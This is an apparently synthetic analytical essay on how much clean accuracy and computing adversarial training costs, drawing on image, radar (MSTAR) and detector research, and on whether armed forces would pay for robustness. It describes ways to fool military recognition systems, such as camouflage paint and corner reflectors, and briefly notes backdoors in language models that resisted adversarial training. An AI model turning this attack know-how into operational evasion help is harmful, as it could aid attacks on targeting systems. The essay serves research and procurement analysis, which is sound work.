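# The accuracy and computing costs of adversarial training, and whether militaries would pay them

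## The claim that robustness is part of fighting power, and the terms it uses

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs that someone has altered to deceive it. The resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training it takes more computing. Armed forces use machine-learning models to pick out vehicles and aircraft in images, and their enemies have an obvious reason to cause errors. The argument that forces will therefore choose robust models unprompted, despite these drawbacks, has several steps, and some are weaker than others.

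### A truck, a camera and a coat of paint

Suppose a drone carries a camera and a classifier, a model that sorts each image into one of a few classes, here "military truck" and "something else". This is close to current practice. The broadcaster RFE/RL describes drones in the war in Ukraine that reportedly have a "choose-and-forget" mode, in which the operator selects an object, possibly one that AI has already flagged, and the drone flies in to strike it.

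The truck's crew wants the classifier to label the truck "something else". They could throw a net over it, which also hides it from people, or look for a paint pattern that makes the model fail even though a person would still see a truck. A photograph of the truck in that paint is an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

Attackers find such a pattern by searching for it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits the first such physical vehicle camouflage to Zhang and colleagues, who aimed it at detectors, models that locate objects in an image as well as identify them. Their method alternates between training a neural network and searching for a camouflage. The network imitates a simulator and the detector together, so that it predicts how the detector will score a vehicle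 in a given camouflage, and the search looks for the camouflage with the lowest predicted score. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) treats the task as photo editing, restyling the vehicle's surface to lower the detector's confidence while keeping the vehicle's structure believable. The paper lists defense intelligence among the uses of vehicle detectors, along with traffic management and urban planning.

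The perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that the classifier's defender assumes the attacker will make. A common budget in image research lets each pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3 percent, which most people would not notice. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when someone attacks each image within the budget. A standard model, which has trained only on unaltered images, can have very high clean accuracy and very low robust accuracy.

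Hardening means any measure that raises robust accuracy, and adversarial training is the main one. The robustness tax is any loss of clean accuracy, or any extra computing, model size or time, that results from hardening.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, so as to make its average loss small. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker alter each image before the loss is computed:

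$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big], \qquad (x,y)\ \text{drawn from}\ D$$

In the formula, x is an image, y its correct label, δ an alteration, and S the set of all alterations within the budget. The inner part, the "max", is the truck crew's job of finding the alteration that makes the model most wrong about one image. E averages this worst-case error over images from D, the range of images the model is likely to be given. The outer part, the "min", is the defender's job of adjusting the parameters to make that average as small as possible.

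Nobody can try every alteration of an image, so the inner search has to be approximate. The method that Mądry and colleagues settled on, projected gradient descent, repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},\, y;\, \theta)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small step α in that direction. If the result exceeds the budget, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest allowed image. After several steps, the model trains on the altered image with its correct label. This training changes the model, so the old attack may no longer be the worst one. The next round therefore needs new attacks, and generating them takes most of the extra computing.

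The formula is attractive because if the loss is small under the worst allowed alteration, it is small under all of them, including those used in attacks nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee requires the search to come close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as strong evidence that the search came close, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could still exist. The loss must also be small, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their model got only 46 percent of images right under the strongest attacks they tried.

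For the truck, the most important term is S, the set of allowed alterations, because the guarantee covers only those. Repainting the whole truck changes it by far more than 3 percent per pixel, so a model hardened against faint pixel noise carries no guarantee against paint. Mądry and colleagues named broader notions of visual similarity as a direction for future research. A buyer therefore has to ask which attacks a supplier means when it calls a military model "robust".

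### Snow, software faults and other ways to fail

The same classifier can fail with no enemy involved. If it is trained on summer photographs and then used in snow, its accuracy may drop because the new images differ from the training data. Researchers call this natural distribution shift. An attacker, by contrast, studies the model to find its weakest point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, formally separates the two problems. A robustness guarantee may need a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do), which natural shift does not supply. High accuracy in snow is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will resist attack.

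Reliability is a broader notion. *The New Iron Triangle*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats it as the testing and assurance that a system behaves as intended nearly all the time in high-stakes settings. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a well-known failure of reliability. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an incoming Scud through at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. Adversarial training would not have fixed the error, because Iraq had not tampered with the battery's inputs.

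*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines safety, in the engineering sense, as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or hazardous way. It lists robustness and reliability among the separate properties that dependable systems need. A classifier could resist every paint pattern and still be unsafe, for instance if it correctly finds trucks and the weapon then strikes them beside a school. CNAS uses "alignment" to mean ensuring that a system pursues the objectives its operators intended. These properties can support one another, but evidence that a system has one does not show that it has the others.

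### The safety tax and its opposite

The idea that safety is a disadvantage in a competition comes from the debate over advanced AI. The reading list of EA Forum's *Alignment Tax* includes a 2017 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the phrase "safety tax" to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance as part of the tax. It describes a range from no tax, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning a system destroys all its usefulness. Christiano's two remedies are to find actors willing to pay the tax and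 to do research that reduces it.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the performance part of the tax as a model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards. For the truck classifier, the equivalent is the clean accuracy of the standard model minus that of the hardened one. The result can be negative if the model improves. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues tested language models on programming problems after giving them a prompt that cast them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language models are evaluated, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

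A negative tax is one form of complementarity, the relation in which more safety also brings more capability, so that a competitor wants both. Jensen and colleagues built the possibility into a model of a technology race. Each competitor divides its computing between safety, $X_s$, and performance, $X_p$:

$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\tau}$$

Here p is performance, s is safety, and A, B, α and β are constants that determine how effectively computing produces each. The exponent τ (θ in the paper) determines the size of the tax. When τ is large, a stronger system is much harder to make safe. When τ is near zero or negative, the tax is small or absent, as might happen "when only safe systems perform well as evaluated by the market". The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which few people would buy if it drove well but crashed often.

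When the tax τ is small or zero, competitors keep safety high even if they are evenly matched, but evenly matched competitors reduce safety when τ is large, which the paper calls probably the more likely case.

In this model, a competitor's chance of winning is its performance, p, divided by the total performance of all competitors. Safety lowers the risk of a disaster that hurts all competitors, but it is not part of that fraction. The military argument goes further by including robustness in p, on the grounds that it wins battles.

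### The claim in five steps

1. Opponents will manipulate what military AI sees.
2. A system that fails when manipulated loses fighting power.
3. So robustness adds to fighting power.
4. Forces want fighting power.
5. So they will buy robustness unprompted.

The first step has good support. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tires laid across their wings. The War Zone reported in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed that the tires were meant to confuse incoming munitions that compare sensor images with stored ones. Tires are a crude adversarial example that changes the image far more than an 8/255 perturbation budget allows, and they cost very little. The second step is also sound, at least where people act on the model's output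 without checking it, and few would dispute the fourth.

The third does not follow from the first two. They establish that failure under attack is harmful, and so that robustness has a gross benefit. Robustness adds to fighting power only by that benefit minus the tax. Suppose, using invented figures, that a standard model classifies 950 of 1,000 truck images correctly and a hardened one 880. If nobody attacks, the hardened model makes 70 more mistakes. If the enemy alters every image, and the standard model then gets 50 right and the hardened one 500, the hardened model makes 450 fewer. The break-even attack rate lies between these two cases, and is the share of inputs that an enemy must attack before the hardened model makes fewer errors. Computing and time also count as part of the tax, because a force could have used them for a second sensor or a faster update.

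None of the 186 hardened image models in *VanillaBench* (2026) matches the best standard model on clean accuracy. Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said in a 2025 presentation that an organization cannot maximize accuracy and adversarial robustness at once and has to set priorities.

Step five also requires a buyer who can see the gain. On a test range with unaltered vehicles, the hardened model in the example looks like the worse product. Its advantage appears only if the testers attack both models competently, in the ways a real enemy would. A procurement office that compares the models on clean accuracy will always choose the standard one, believing it has more fighting power.

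### Who argues that dependable systems win

Several organizations have argued that dependability and military advantage go together. Their arguments are relevant to step three, though none is mainly about adversarial robustness.

CNAS argues that, until recently, military AI systems were not capable enough for demanding work. As they improve, commanders will want to give them more data, links to command systems and open internet access, but will hesitate unless they trust them. Trust then becomes the "binding constraint", and the advantage goes to whoever can field systems they can rely on. CNAS names adversarial compromise as a risk and notes that many tools detect and mitigate both it and misalignment. But its evidence and recommendations chiefly concern misalignment, which can arise in training with no enemy present. It mentions adversarial training as one of the treatments that failed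 to remove hidden backdoors from language models.

ARI's argument is about procurement. Defense planners have long said that a program can have at most two of speed, cost and capability. ARI holds that AI has made cost less pressing, that reliability has replaced it among the three, and that the Pentagon is sacrificing reliability, as the department's January 2026 AI strategy suggests. ARI considers this a mistake even on military grounds, since a fast, sophisticated targeting system with many false positives is a liability. The example it wants followed is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers, security staff and operations staff in one team and delivered war-planning software within months. The example reasonably supports testing early, which finds faults and saves rework, but it applies poorly to adversarial training, which produces a different model, often one with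 more errors on clean images. ARI's objection to false positives could then count against hardening.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, come closest to considering the enemy's point of view. They argue that the rush to adopt AI has lowered the safety thresholds that defense engineering built up during the Cold War, and that this "may be precisely what disadvantages" the United States against China, because it leaves weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. The weaknesses they describe are mostly in the supply chain, where military systems built on commercial models inherit flaws that give attackers access to data or model parameters. An enemy who repaints a truck to fool an AI system doesn't need that access. They also don't ask how much fixing a given weakness would reduce accuracy.

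All three also doubt that the market or the armed forces will make systems dependable without outside intervention. CNAS expects competition to make AI companies underinvest in alignment research, and wants the government to fund that research and build its own means of evaluation. ARI asks Congress to require reliability certification. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic bodies, rather than AI companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. All three sources can be cited for the view that dependable systems win wars, but hardly for step five.

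## How much accuracy adversarial training costs in image recognition

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is easiest to measure in image recognition, because researchers have hardened hundreds of image models and tested them in the same way. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 preprint by Niklas Bunzel of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, uses these results to show how accurate the same networks would have been with ordinary training. Papers on hardening report a model's clean and robust accuracy but usually leave out this comparison, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84 percent can't tell whether hardening lowered it by 2 points or 10.

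### How researchers test hardened models

The 186 models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with a program called AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four different attacks and has no settings for the tester to adjust. Using several attacks matters because a model trained against one may fail against others, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) points out. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

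*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four fast versions of adversarial training on the same network, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. The simplest version, in which the attack takes one large step instead of many small ones, produced a model with the highest clean accuracy of the four, 84.9 percent, but a robust accuracy of zero under AutoAttack. The other three had clean accuracies between 74.7 and 80.1 percent and robust accuracies between 35.8 and 42.4 percent.

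### The gap between hardened and standard models

*VanillaBench* covers four test settings. Two use CIFAR-10, one uses CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 classes, and one uses ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In three settings, the budget limits the change to each pixel. In the other, it limits the total change across the image to an ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.5.

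| Test setting | Hardened models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Gap to best standard model (points) | Gap to standard model of same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
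| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The gap depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. The best standard model on ImageNet gets 91.0 percent of images right, 17.9 points more than the average hardened model. The median standard model is only 9.5 points ahead of that average. Comparing each hardened model with the best standard model available in the year it was published gives almost the same gap as using the best from any year, because the leading standard models appeared early, in 2019 and 2020 for CIFAR and in 2022 for ImageNet.

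The fairest way to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy is to compare models with the same architecture, trained with and without it. On CIFAR-10, the best standard model classifies 99.5 percent of images correctly, while WideResNet-28-10, a network researchers often use for adversarial training, gets 96.0 percent with ordinary training. If an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 gets 88 percent, it is 11.5 points behind the best model, but adversarial training accounts for 8 of those points and the difference between the two standard models accounts for the other 3.5.

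A military buyer may still care about the larger gap. If it sees no need for robustness, it can use the best standard model it can find. If nobody has adversarially trained a network of that quality, choosing a robust model means giving up the full difference in accuracy.

A separate measurement supports the matched figure for ImageNet. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues tested 326 image models, including 11 hardened ones that they could pair with standard counterparts. The standard models averaged 82 percent clean accuracy, and the hardened ones averaged 74 percent.

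Comparisons between unmatched models don't show how much accuracy a given network loses through adversarial training, and their results can conflict. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied 18 standard ImageNet models published between 2012 and 2017, and found that an attacker could generally fool the more accurate ones with smaller changes to an image. They fitted a line through the models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. Along that line, halving the error rate reduced the necessary change per pixel by about 0.02 of the brightness range, which is roughly 60 percent of the change needed to fool AlexNet, the oldest model. Among the 326 newer models that Hesse and colleagues studied, the more accurate ones tended to be more robust.

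### How reliable the figures are

*VanillaBench* has a single author, Bunzel, who found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture of 94 of the 184 matched models and used that of a related network instead. This makes the matched gaps less reliable. With exact matches only, the gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel budget and 4.0 with the total budget. On ImageNet it stays at 8.5 because every match there was exact.

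On CIFAR-100 the exact-match gap is 14.0 points. The table gives 17.5, which looks too high. The paper's figures imply a standard accuracy of 95.34 percent for the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the same accuracy it lists for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. The 14-point gap is safer, although it is based on only ten models. Some of the paper's captions also contradict its tables. One caption says no hardened CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy above 64 percent, but the tables give an average of 87.5 percent.

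Other choices probably make the loss of accuracy look too small. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR models with per-pixel budgets had extra training data, which the published standard versions of those networks generally lacked. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the accuracies of standard networks trained with their original recipes, although improved recipes exist. An outdated baseline may explain why one hardened ImageNet model is 0.39 percentage points more accurate than its standard counterpart.

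### Whether the gap has narrowed

The accuracy gap between hardened and standard models shrank between 2019 and 2024. On ImageNet, the hardened models of 2019 averaged 62.6 percent clean accuracy, 25 points below the best standard model of the time. The 2024 models averaged 77.4 percent, 13.7 points below the best standard model of that year. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points.

Part of the improvement came from better training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested two hardened versions of the same network, Swin-B, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The 2022 version had a clean accuracy of 75.3 percent and a robust accuracy of 38.8 percent. The 2024 version reached 79.1 and 53.1 percent, so robust accuracy can rise without clean accuracy falling.

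The newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so what has happened since is less clear. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own ImageNet benchmark, reports a clean accuracy of 75.05 percent for its best model, also a Swin-B, which is below the RobustBench average for 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to hardened networks that raised accuracy under attack by 5 points for one small network on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy dropped a little further, which the paper calls a common trade-off. Neither paper's goal was record clean accuracy, so better hardened models may exist, but these results don't suggest that the loss of clean accuracy has disappeared.

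### What raises or lowers the cost

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy much more when the budget is larger. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the most robust of the four training methods gave a clean accuracy of 89.0 percent at 2/255, 85.7 percent at 4/255 and 79.8 percent at 8/255. The network was a WideResNet-28-10, which reached 96.0 percent with standard training in a different set-up, so the losses are roughly 7, 10 and 16 points. Robust accuracy also fell, from 76.1 percent at 2/255 to 42.4 percent at 8/255, because a larger budget lets the attacker change the image more.

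Even larger budgets leave almost no protection. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.0 percent at 8/255, 22.3 percent at 16/255 and 11.5 percent at 32/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. A defender therefore can't protect against a repainted truck just by raising the per-pixel budget.

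Adversarial training also seems to reduce accuracy more when there are more classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 and the same budget of 8/255, yet the exact-match gap is 14.0 points instead of 7.9. The gain in robustness is also smaller, as the network with a robust accuracy of 47.0 percent on CIFAR-10 reached only 23.8 percent on CIFAR-100 with the same training. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 and a smaller gap, but its budget is half as large and its photographs have a higher resolution, so the number of classes is not the only difference. The drone's classifier, with only two classes, might lose less accuracy than these networks did, provided the two classes are easy to tell apart.

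The accuracy loss also depends on the type of perturbation, although it is probably low in the total-change setting partly because that setting allows only a small change. A CIFAR image has 3,072 brightness values, 32 by 32 pixels in three colors. Changing every value by 8/255 adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 that this setting allows. But the attacker can concentrate the whole 0.5 on a few pixels.

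### Uneven losses across classes

Average accuracy is a poor guide for a user who depends on one class. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the class-by-class errors of the same network trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training at 8/255.

| Class | Clean error, standard model (%) | Clean error, hardened model (%) | Error under attack, hardened model (%) |
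|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

The standard model got every attacked image wrong, so adversarial training helped all four classes. But cats lost the most clean accuracy, 23.5 points, and gained the least protection. Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. That is right in percentage points, but errors roughly tripled for both cats and cars, and grew by a slightly larger factor for cars. Cars lost only a few points of accuracy because they started with few errors.

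Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, looked for the same pattern in other networks and in data ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Standard models already did worse on some classes than on others, and adversarial training usually widened the differences. On a given set of photographs, different networks were weak on mostly the same classes, and changing the training settings on CIFAR-10 made little difference. They therefore suspect that the images are the cause, since cats and dogs, for example, share many features and models confuse them. They also warn that an attacker can target the weakest class.

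According to *GF-Score* (2026), robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 points between classes. The paper lists attempts to narrow this gap from 2021 to 2026, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved. On ImageNet as a whole, however, adversarial training has a modest effect on class differences. Hesse and colleagues scored models for class balance, where 1 would mean equal accuracy and equal average confidence in every class. The adversarially trained models averaged 0.78 and the standard ones 0.80.

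None of these studies tested military vehicles. But distinguishing army trucks from civilian trucks of similar build is more like distinguishing cats from dogs than cars from ships, so adversarial training may reduce accuracy on that task by more than the average.

### Backgrounds, natural change and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training might also make a model worse at handling changes that no enemy caused. A classifier that has mostly seen trucks on roads may treat the road as evidence of a truck, and then miss one parked in a field. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, investigated whether adversarial training increases this reliance on backgrounds. They compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard models of the same two architectures. Ten were trained against attacks with a limit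 on the total change to an image, and ten against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel.

One test used pictures with the object's background replaced. In one version, the new background came from another picture of the same class, so it was still a useful clue. In the other, the background was random. The more a model's accuracy dropped between the two versions, the more it relied on the background. Nine of the ten models with a total limit had a larger drop than the standard model, but only five of the ten with a per-pixel limit did. One of the total-limit models lost 18.9 percent of its accuracy, compared with 9.7 percent for its standard counterpart.

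In a second test, models had to tell land birds from water birds. In training, 95 percent of the birds appeared against a matching background of land or water. When the backgrounds no longer matched, all ten total-limit models and six of the ten per-pixel models lost more accuracy than the standard models. The hardened models also lost a larger share of their accuracy than the standard models on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. On images degraded by noise or blur, both kinds of model lost about the same share.

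Hesse and colleagues found hardly any effect in a similar background test. Their hardened models scored 0.93 and the standard ones 0.94, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hardened models relied far more on an object's shape and less on its texture. Perhaps for that reason, they kept slightly more of their clean accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings, 63 percent against 60, though this difference was not significant either. But their clean accuracy was 8 points lower, so they got roughly 47 percent of such images right, compared with 49 percent for the standard models.

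The evidence that adversarial training makes models rely more on backgrounds is fairly strong for models trained with a limit on the total change to an image. It is weak for models trained with per-pixel limits, which include most RobustBench models, because five out of ten and six out of ten are close to what chance would produce. A buyer could test for the effect cheaply by photographing the same trucks in different terrain and comparing the adversarially trained and standard models on the pictures.

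A more serious doubt is whether hardened models resist attacks that differ from those used in training, because resistance to attack is what the buyer gets in return for the lost accuracy. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 hardened models from RobustBench with standard models of the same architectures. The hardened models were less confident in their wrong answers, which could help an operator decide what to check. As expected, they were also much more accurate against projected gradient descent, the attack that most adversarial training uses.

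The researchers then tried an attack that makes random changes to images and needs no knowledge of the model's internals. To their surprise, the standard models did at least as well as the hardened ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They suspect that hardened models adapt too closely to the attacks they trained on. On ImageNet, the standard model's accuracy collapsed under both kinds of attack, though few hardened models were available for comparison. If the CIFAR result also held for military classifiers, a force whose enemy cannot inspect its models might give up clean accuracy for little protection.

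## The cost in radar recognition, malware detection and language models

Besides sorting photographs, armed forces use machine learning to read radar images, scan program files for malicious code and answer questions in plain language. Attackers have different methods in each case, and defenders give up different things when they harden a model.

### Radar images of vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image of the ground. It works at night and through smoke and bad weather. Because people find the images hard to interpret, *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the radar's owner probably relies on software to read them and that an attacker has little need to be subtle.

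The truck's crew would have to break into the enemy's radar system to change the image directly. Fixing corner reflectors to the truck would be easier. Each reflector is a set of plates, joined at angles, that sends a strong echo back to the radar and adds a bright mark to the image.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) at China's National University of Defense Technology simulated such an attack in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*. They used a physical model that predicts the mark a reflector leaves, given its strength, position, length and orientation. The attack starts with random reflectors and adjusts these properties step by step to raise the classifier's loss, much as projected gradient descent adjusts pixels. No reflector may return a stronger echo than the vehicle. With three reflectors, the attack fooled eight standard networks 87 percent of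 the time on average.

The researchers then hardened one of the eight networks, a small one designed for radar, by training one copy against reflectors and another against pixel changes. The images came from MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, including tanks, armored personnel carriers and a truck.

| Test | Standard model (% correct) | Trained against reflectors (% correct) | Trained against pixel changes (% correct) |
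|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One reflector | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two reflectors | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three reflectors | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| Pixel changes up to 4/255 | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training against reflectors lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 17 extra errors in a test set of 2,425 images, but raised accuracy under attack with three reflectors by 38 points. The test attack searched much more thoroughly for good reflector positions than the training attack, so the model's resistance was not limited to attacks as weak as those it had trained on.

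The copy trained against pixel changes lost more clean accuracy and gained almost nothing against reflectors. A force that bought it for its 86.5 percent robust accuracy would be nearly as exposed as before to a crew with three reflectors. Pixel changes fooled the copy trained against reflectors far more often than they fooled the standard model. That weakness may be acceptable in radar, where the enemy can reach the truck but can rarely change the pixels, though clean accuracy doesn't measure it.

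*FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports no loss of clean accuracy. The method, developed with support from the US Army Research Laboratory, first trains a network to represent all images of the same kind of vehicle in similar ways, whether clean or attacked. It then adds a simple classifier and trains the whole network on clean and attacked images together. Clean accuracy was 99.7 percent, against 99.6 for a standard network of the same type, and accuracy under attack rose from 44.5 to 94.4 percent. The test attacks used reflectors on the vehicle and pixel changes of up to 8/255. The network had trained against both, so the result is not evidence that it would resist other attacks.

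The same paper lists a clean accuracy of only 60.47 percent for plain adversarial training, which would mean a loss of almost 40 points. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from a smaller network and the paper lists the same number, to two decimal places, for robust accuracy, which would be a strange coincidence.

Other results also make it look wrong. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained three networks on MSTAR at the same 8/255 budget, as a first step toward shrinking them to fit on small satellites. After this training, the networks had clean accuracies of 92.3, 94.8 and 97.6 percent, and robust accuracies between 75 and 84 percent. The network with 92.3 percent was AlexNet, which reached 96.3 percent with ordinary training in Peng and colleagues' study. The two studies prepared their images differently, so the 4-point gap is only a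 rough estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

### Why high scores on MSTAR prove little

A loss of 0 to 4 points is smaller than the matched gap of about 8 points that *VanillaBench* found for CIFAR-10 at the same budget. This smaller loss would support step three of the military argument if MSTAR were a demanding test.

MSTAR dates from the 1990s. In the version Peng and colleagues used, all the images in a class show the same vehicle. The radar looked down at 17 degrees for the training images and at 15 degrees for the test images. A network is therefore tested on the same ten vehicles it trained on, seen from almost the same angle. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, calls the similar backgrounds in the training and test images a major deficiency. It also says that researchers know all the test images in advance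 and can tune their methods to them.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the backgrounds matter because they differ between vehicle classes, so a network can rely on them. To measure this reliance, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. A modern network trained on these frames still classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

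This casts doubt on the finding that hardening reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Reflectors on a vehicle leave most of the surrounding ground unchanged, so a model that relied on the ground would resist them and keep its clean accuracy. Training against reflectors may even teach a model to rely on the ground. Such a model would look robust on MSTAR but fail when the vehicle moved to different ground. Researchers could check for this by blacking out the vehicle, as Shaya did, and comparing how well hardened and standard models classify what remains.

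Shaya also tested a newer and larger collection, ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. The network got 90.8 percent right when training and test images came from the same scenes. Training it on two simple scenes and testing it on three cluttered ones lowered that to 22.8 percent. Using only the vehicle from each image, in both training and testing, raised accuracy to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors. Viewing angle was just as important. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

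A drop of a few points in clean accuracy hardly matters beside losses of this size, but the drop could be larger on a harder test. On photographs it was larger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, and MSTAR is so easy for standard models that it may understate the drop. On a set of ship images with five classes, the hardened networks of Wickramasinghe and colleagues classified only 45 to 55 percent of clean images correctly. They were trained on just 500 images, with some classes far more common than others, so the low scores can't be attributed to hardening without a comparison to a standard model trained on the same images.

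### How realistic the radar attacks are

According to Lemeire and colleagues, reflector attacks have been evaluated only in simulation, never against a radar in flight. Earlier attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction and could point each reflector at the radar. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and looked for reflector positions that would work over a range of directions. In simulation, four reflectors still fooled one classifier 69.1 percent of the time, though the attacker had full knowledge of it.

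Some of the simulated positions could hardly work in practice. Peng and colleagues allowed reflectors in the vehicle's radar shadow, the area behind it that the pulses barely reach. In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023), Ye, Kannan and colleagues object that a reflector there would be almost invisible to the radar, and that the shadow moves whenever the radar does. They allowed reflectors only on the vehicle, where they can also move with it. They too tested their attack only in simulation, on 100 MSTAR images.

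The assumption that most favors the attacker is that he can study the classifier, or at least its training data, both of which militaries guard. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who has neither but knows his own vehicles well enough to simulate radar images of them. He trains a substitute classifier on these images and hopes that attacks that fool it will also fool the real one. Relying on simulated images reduced the best average success rate from about 80 percent to about 40 percent, with pixel changes of up to 16/255.

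A standard classifier in the field would therefore probably do better under attack than the 8.1 percent in the table, so hardening would gain less than 38 points. But an attack that works 40 percent of the time is still worth the price of a few reflectors.

### Finding vehicles from the air

To find a truck in a wide view, a drone needs a detector rather than a classifier. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces them or reports some that aren't there.

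Adversarial training seems to hurt detectors much more than classifiers. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), which used ordinary photographs, reports a drop of nearly 30 percent in mAP on clean images, from a standard detector's 77.5 percent, with only limited robustness. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a paper on overhead images that is unrelated to the radar project of the same name, cites a 36 percent decrease in clean mAP for another hardened detector.

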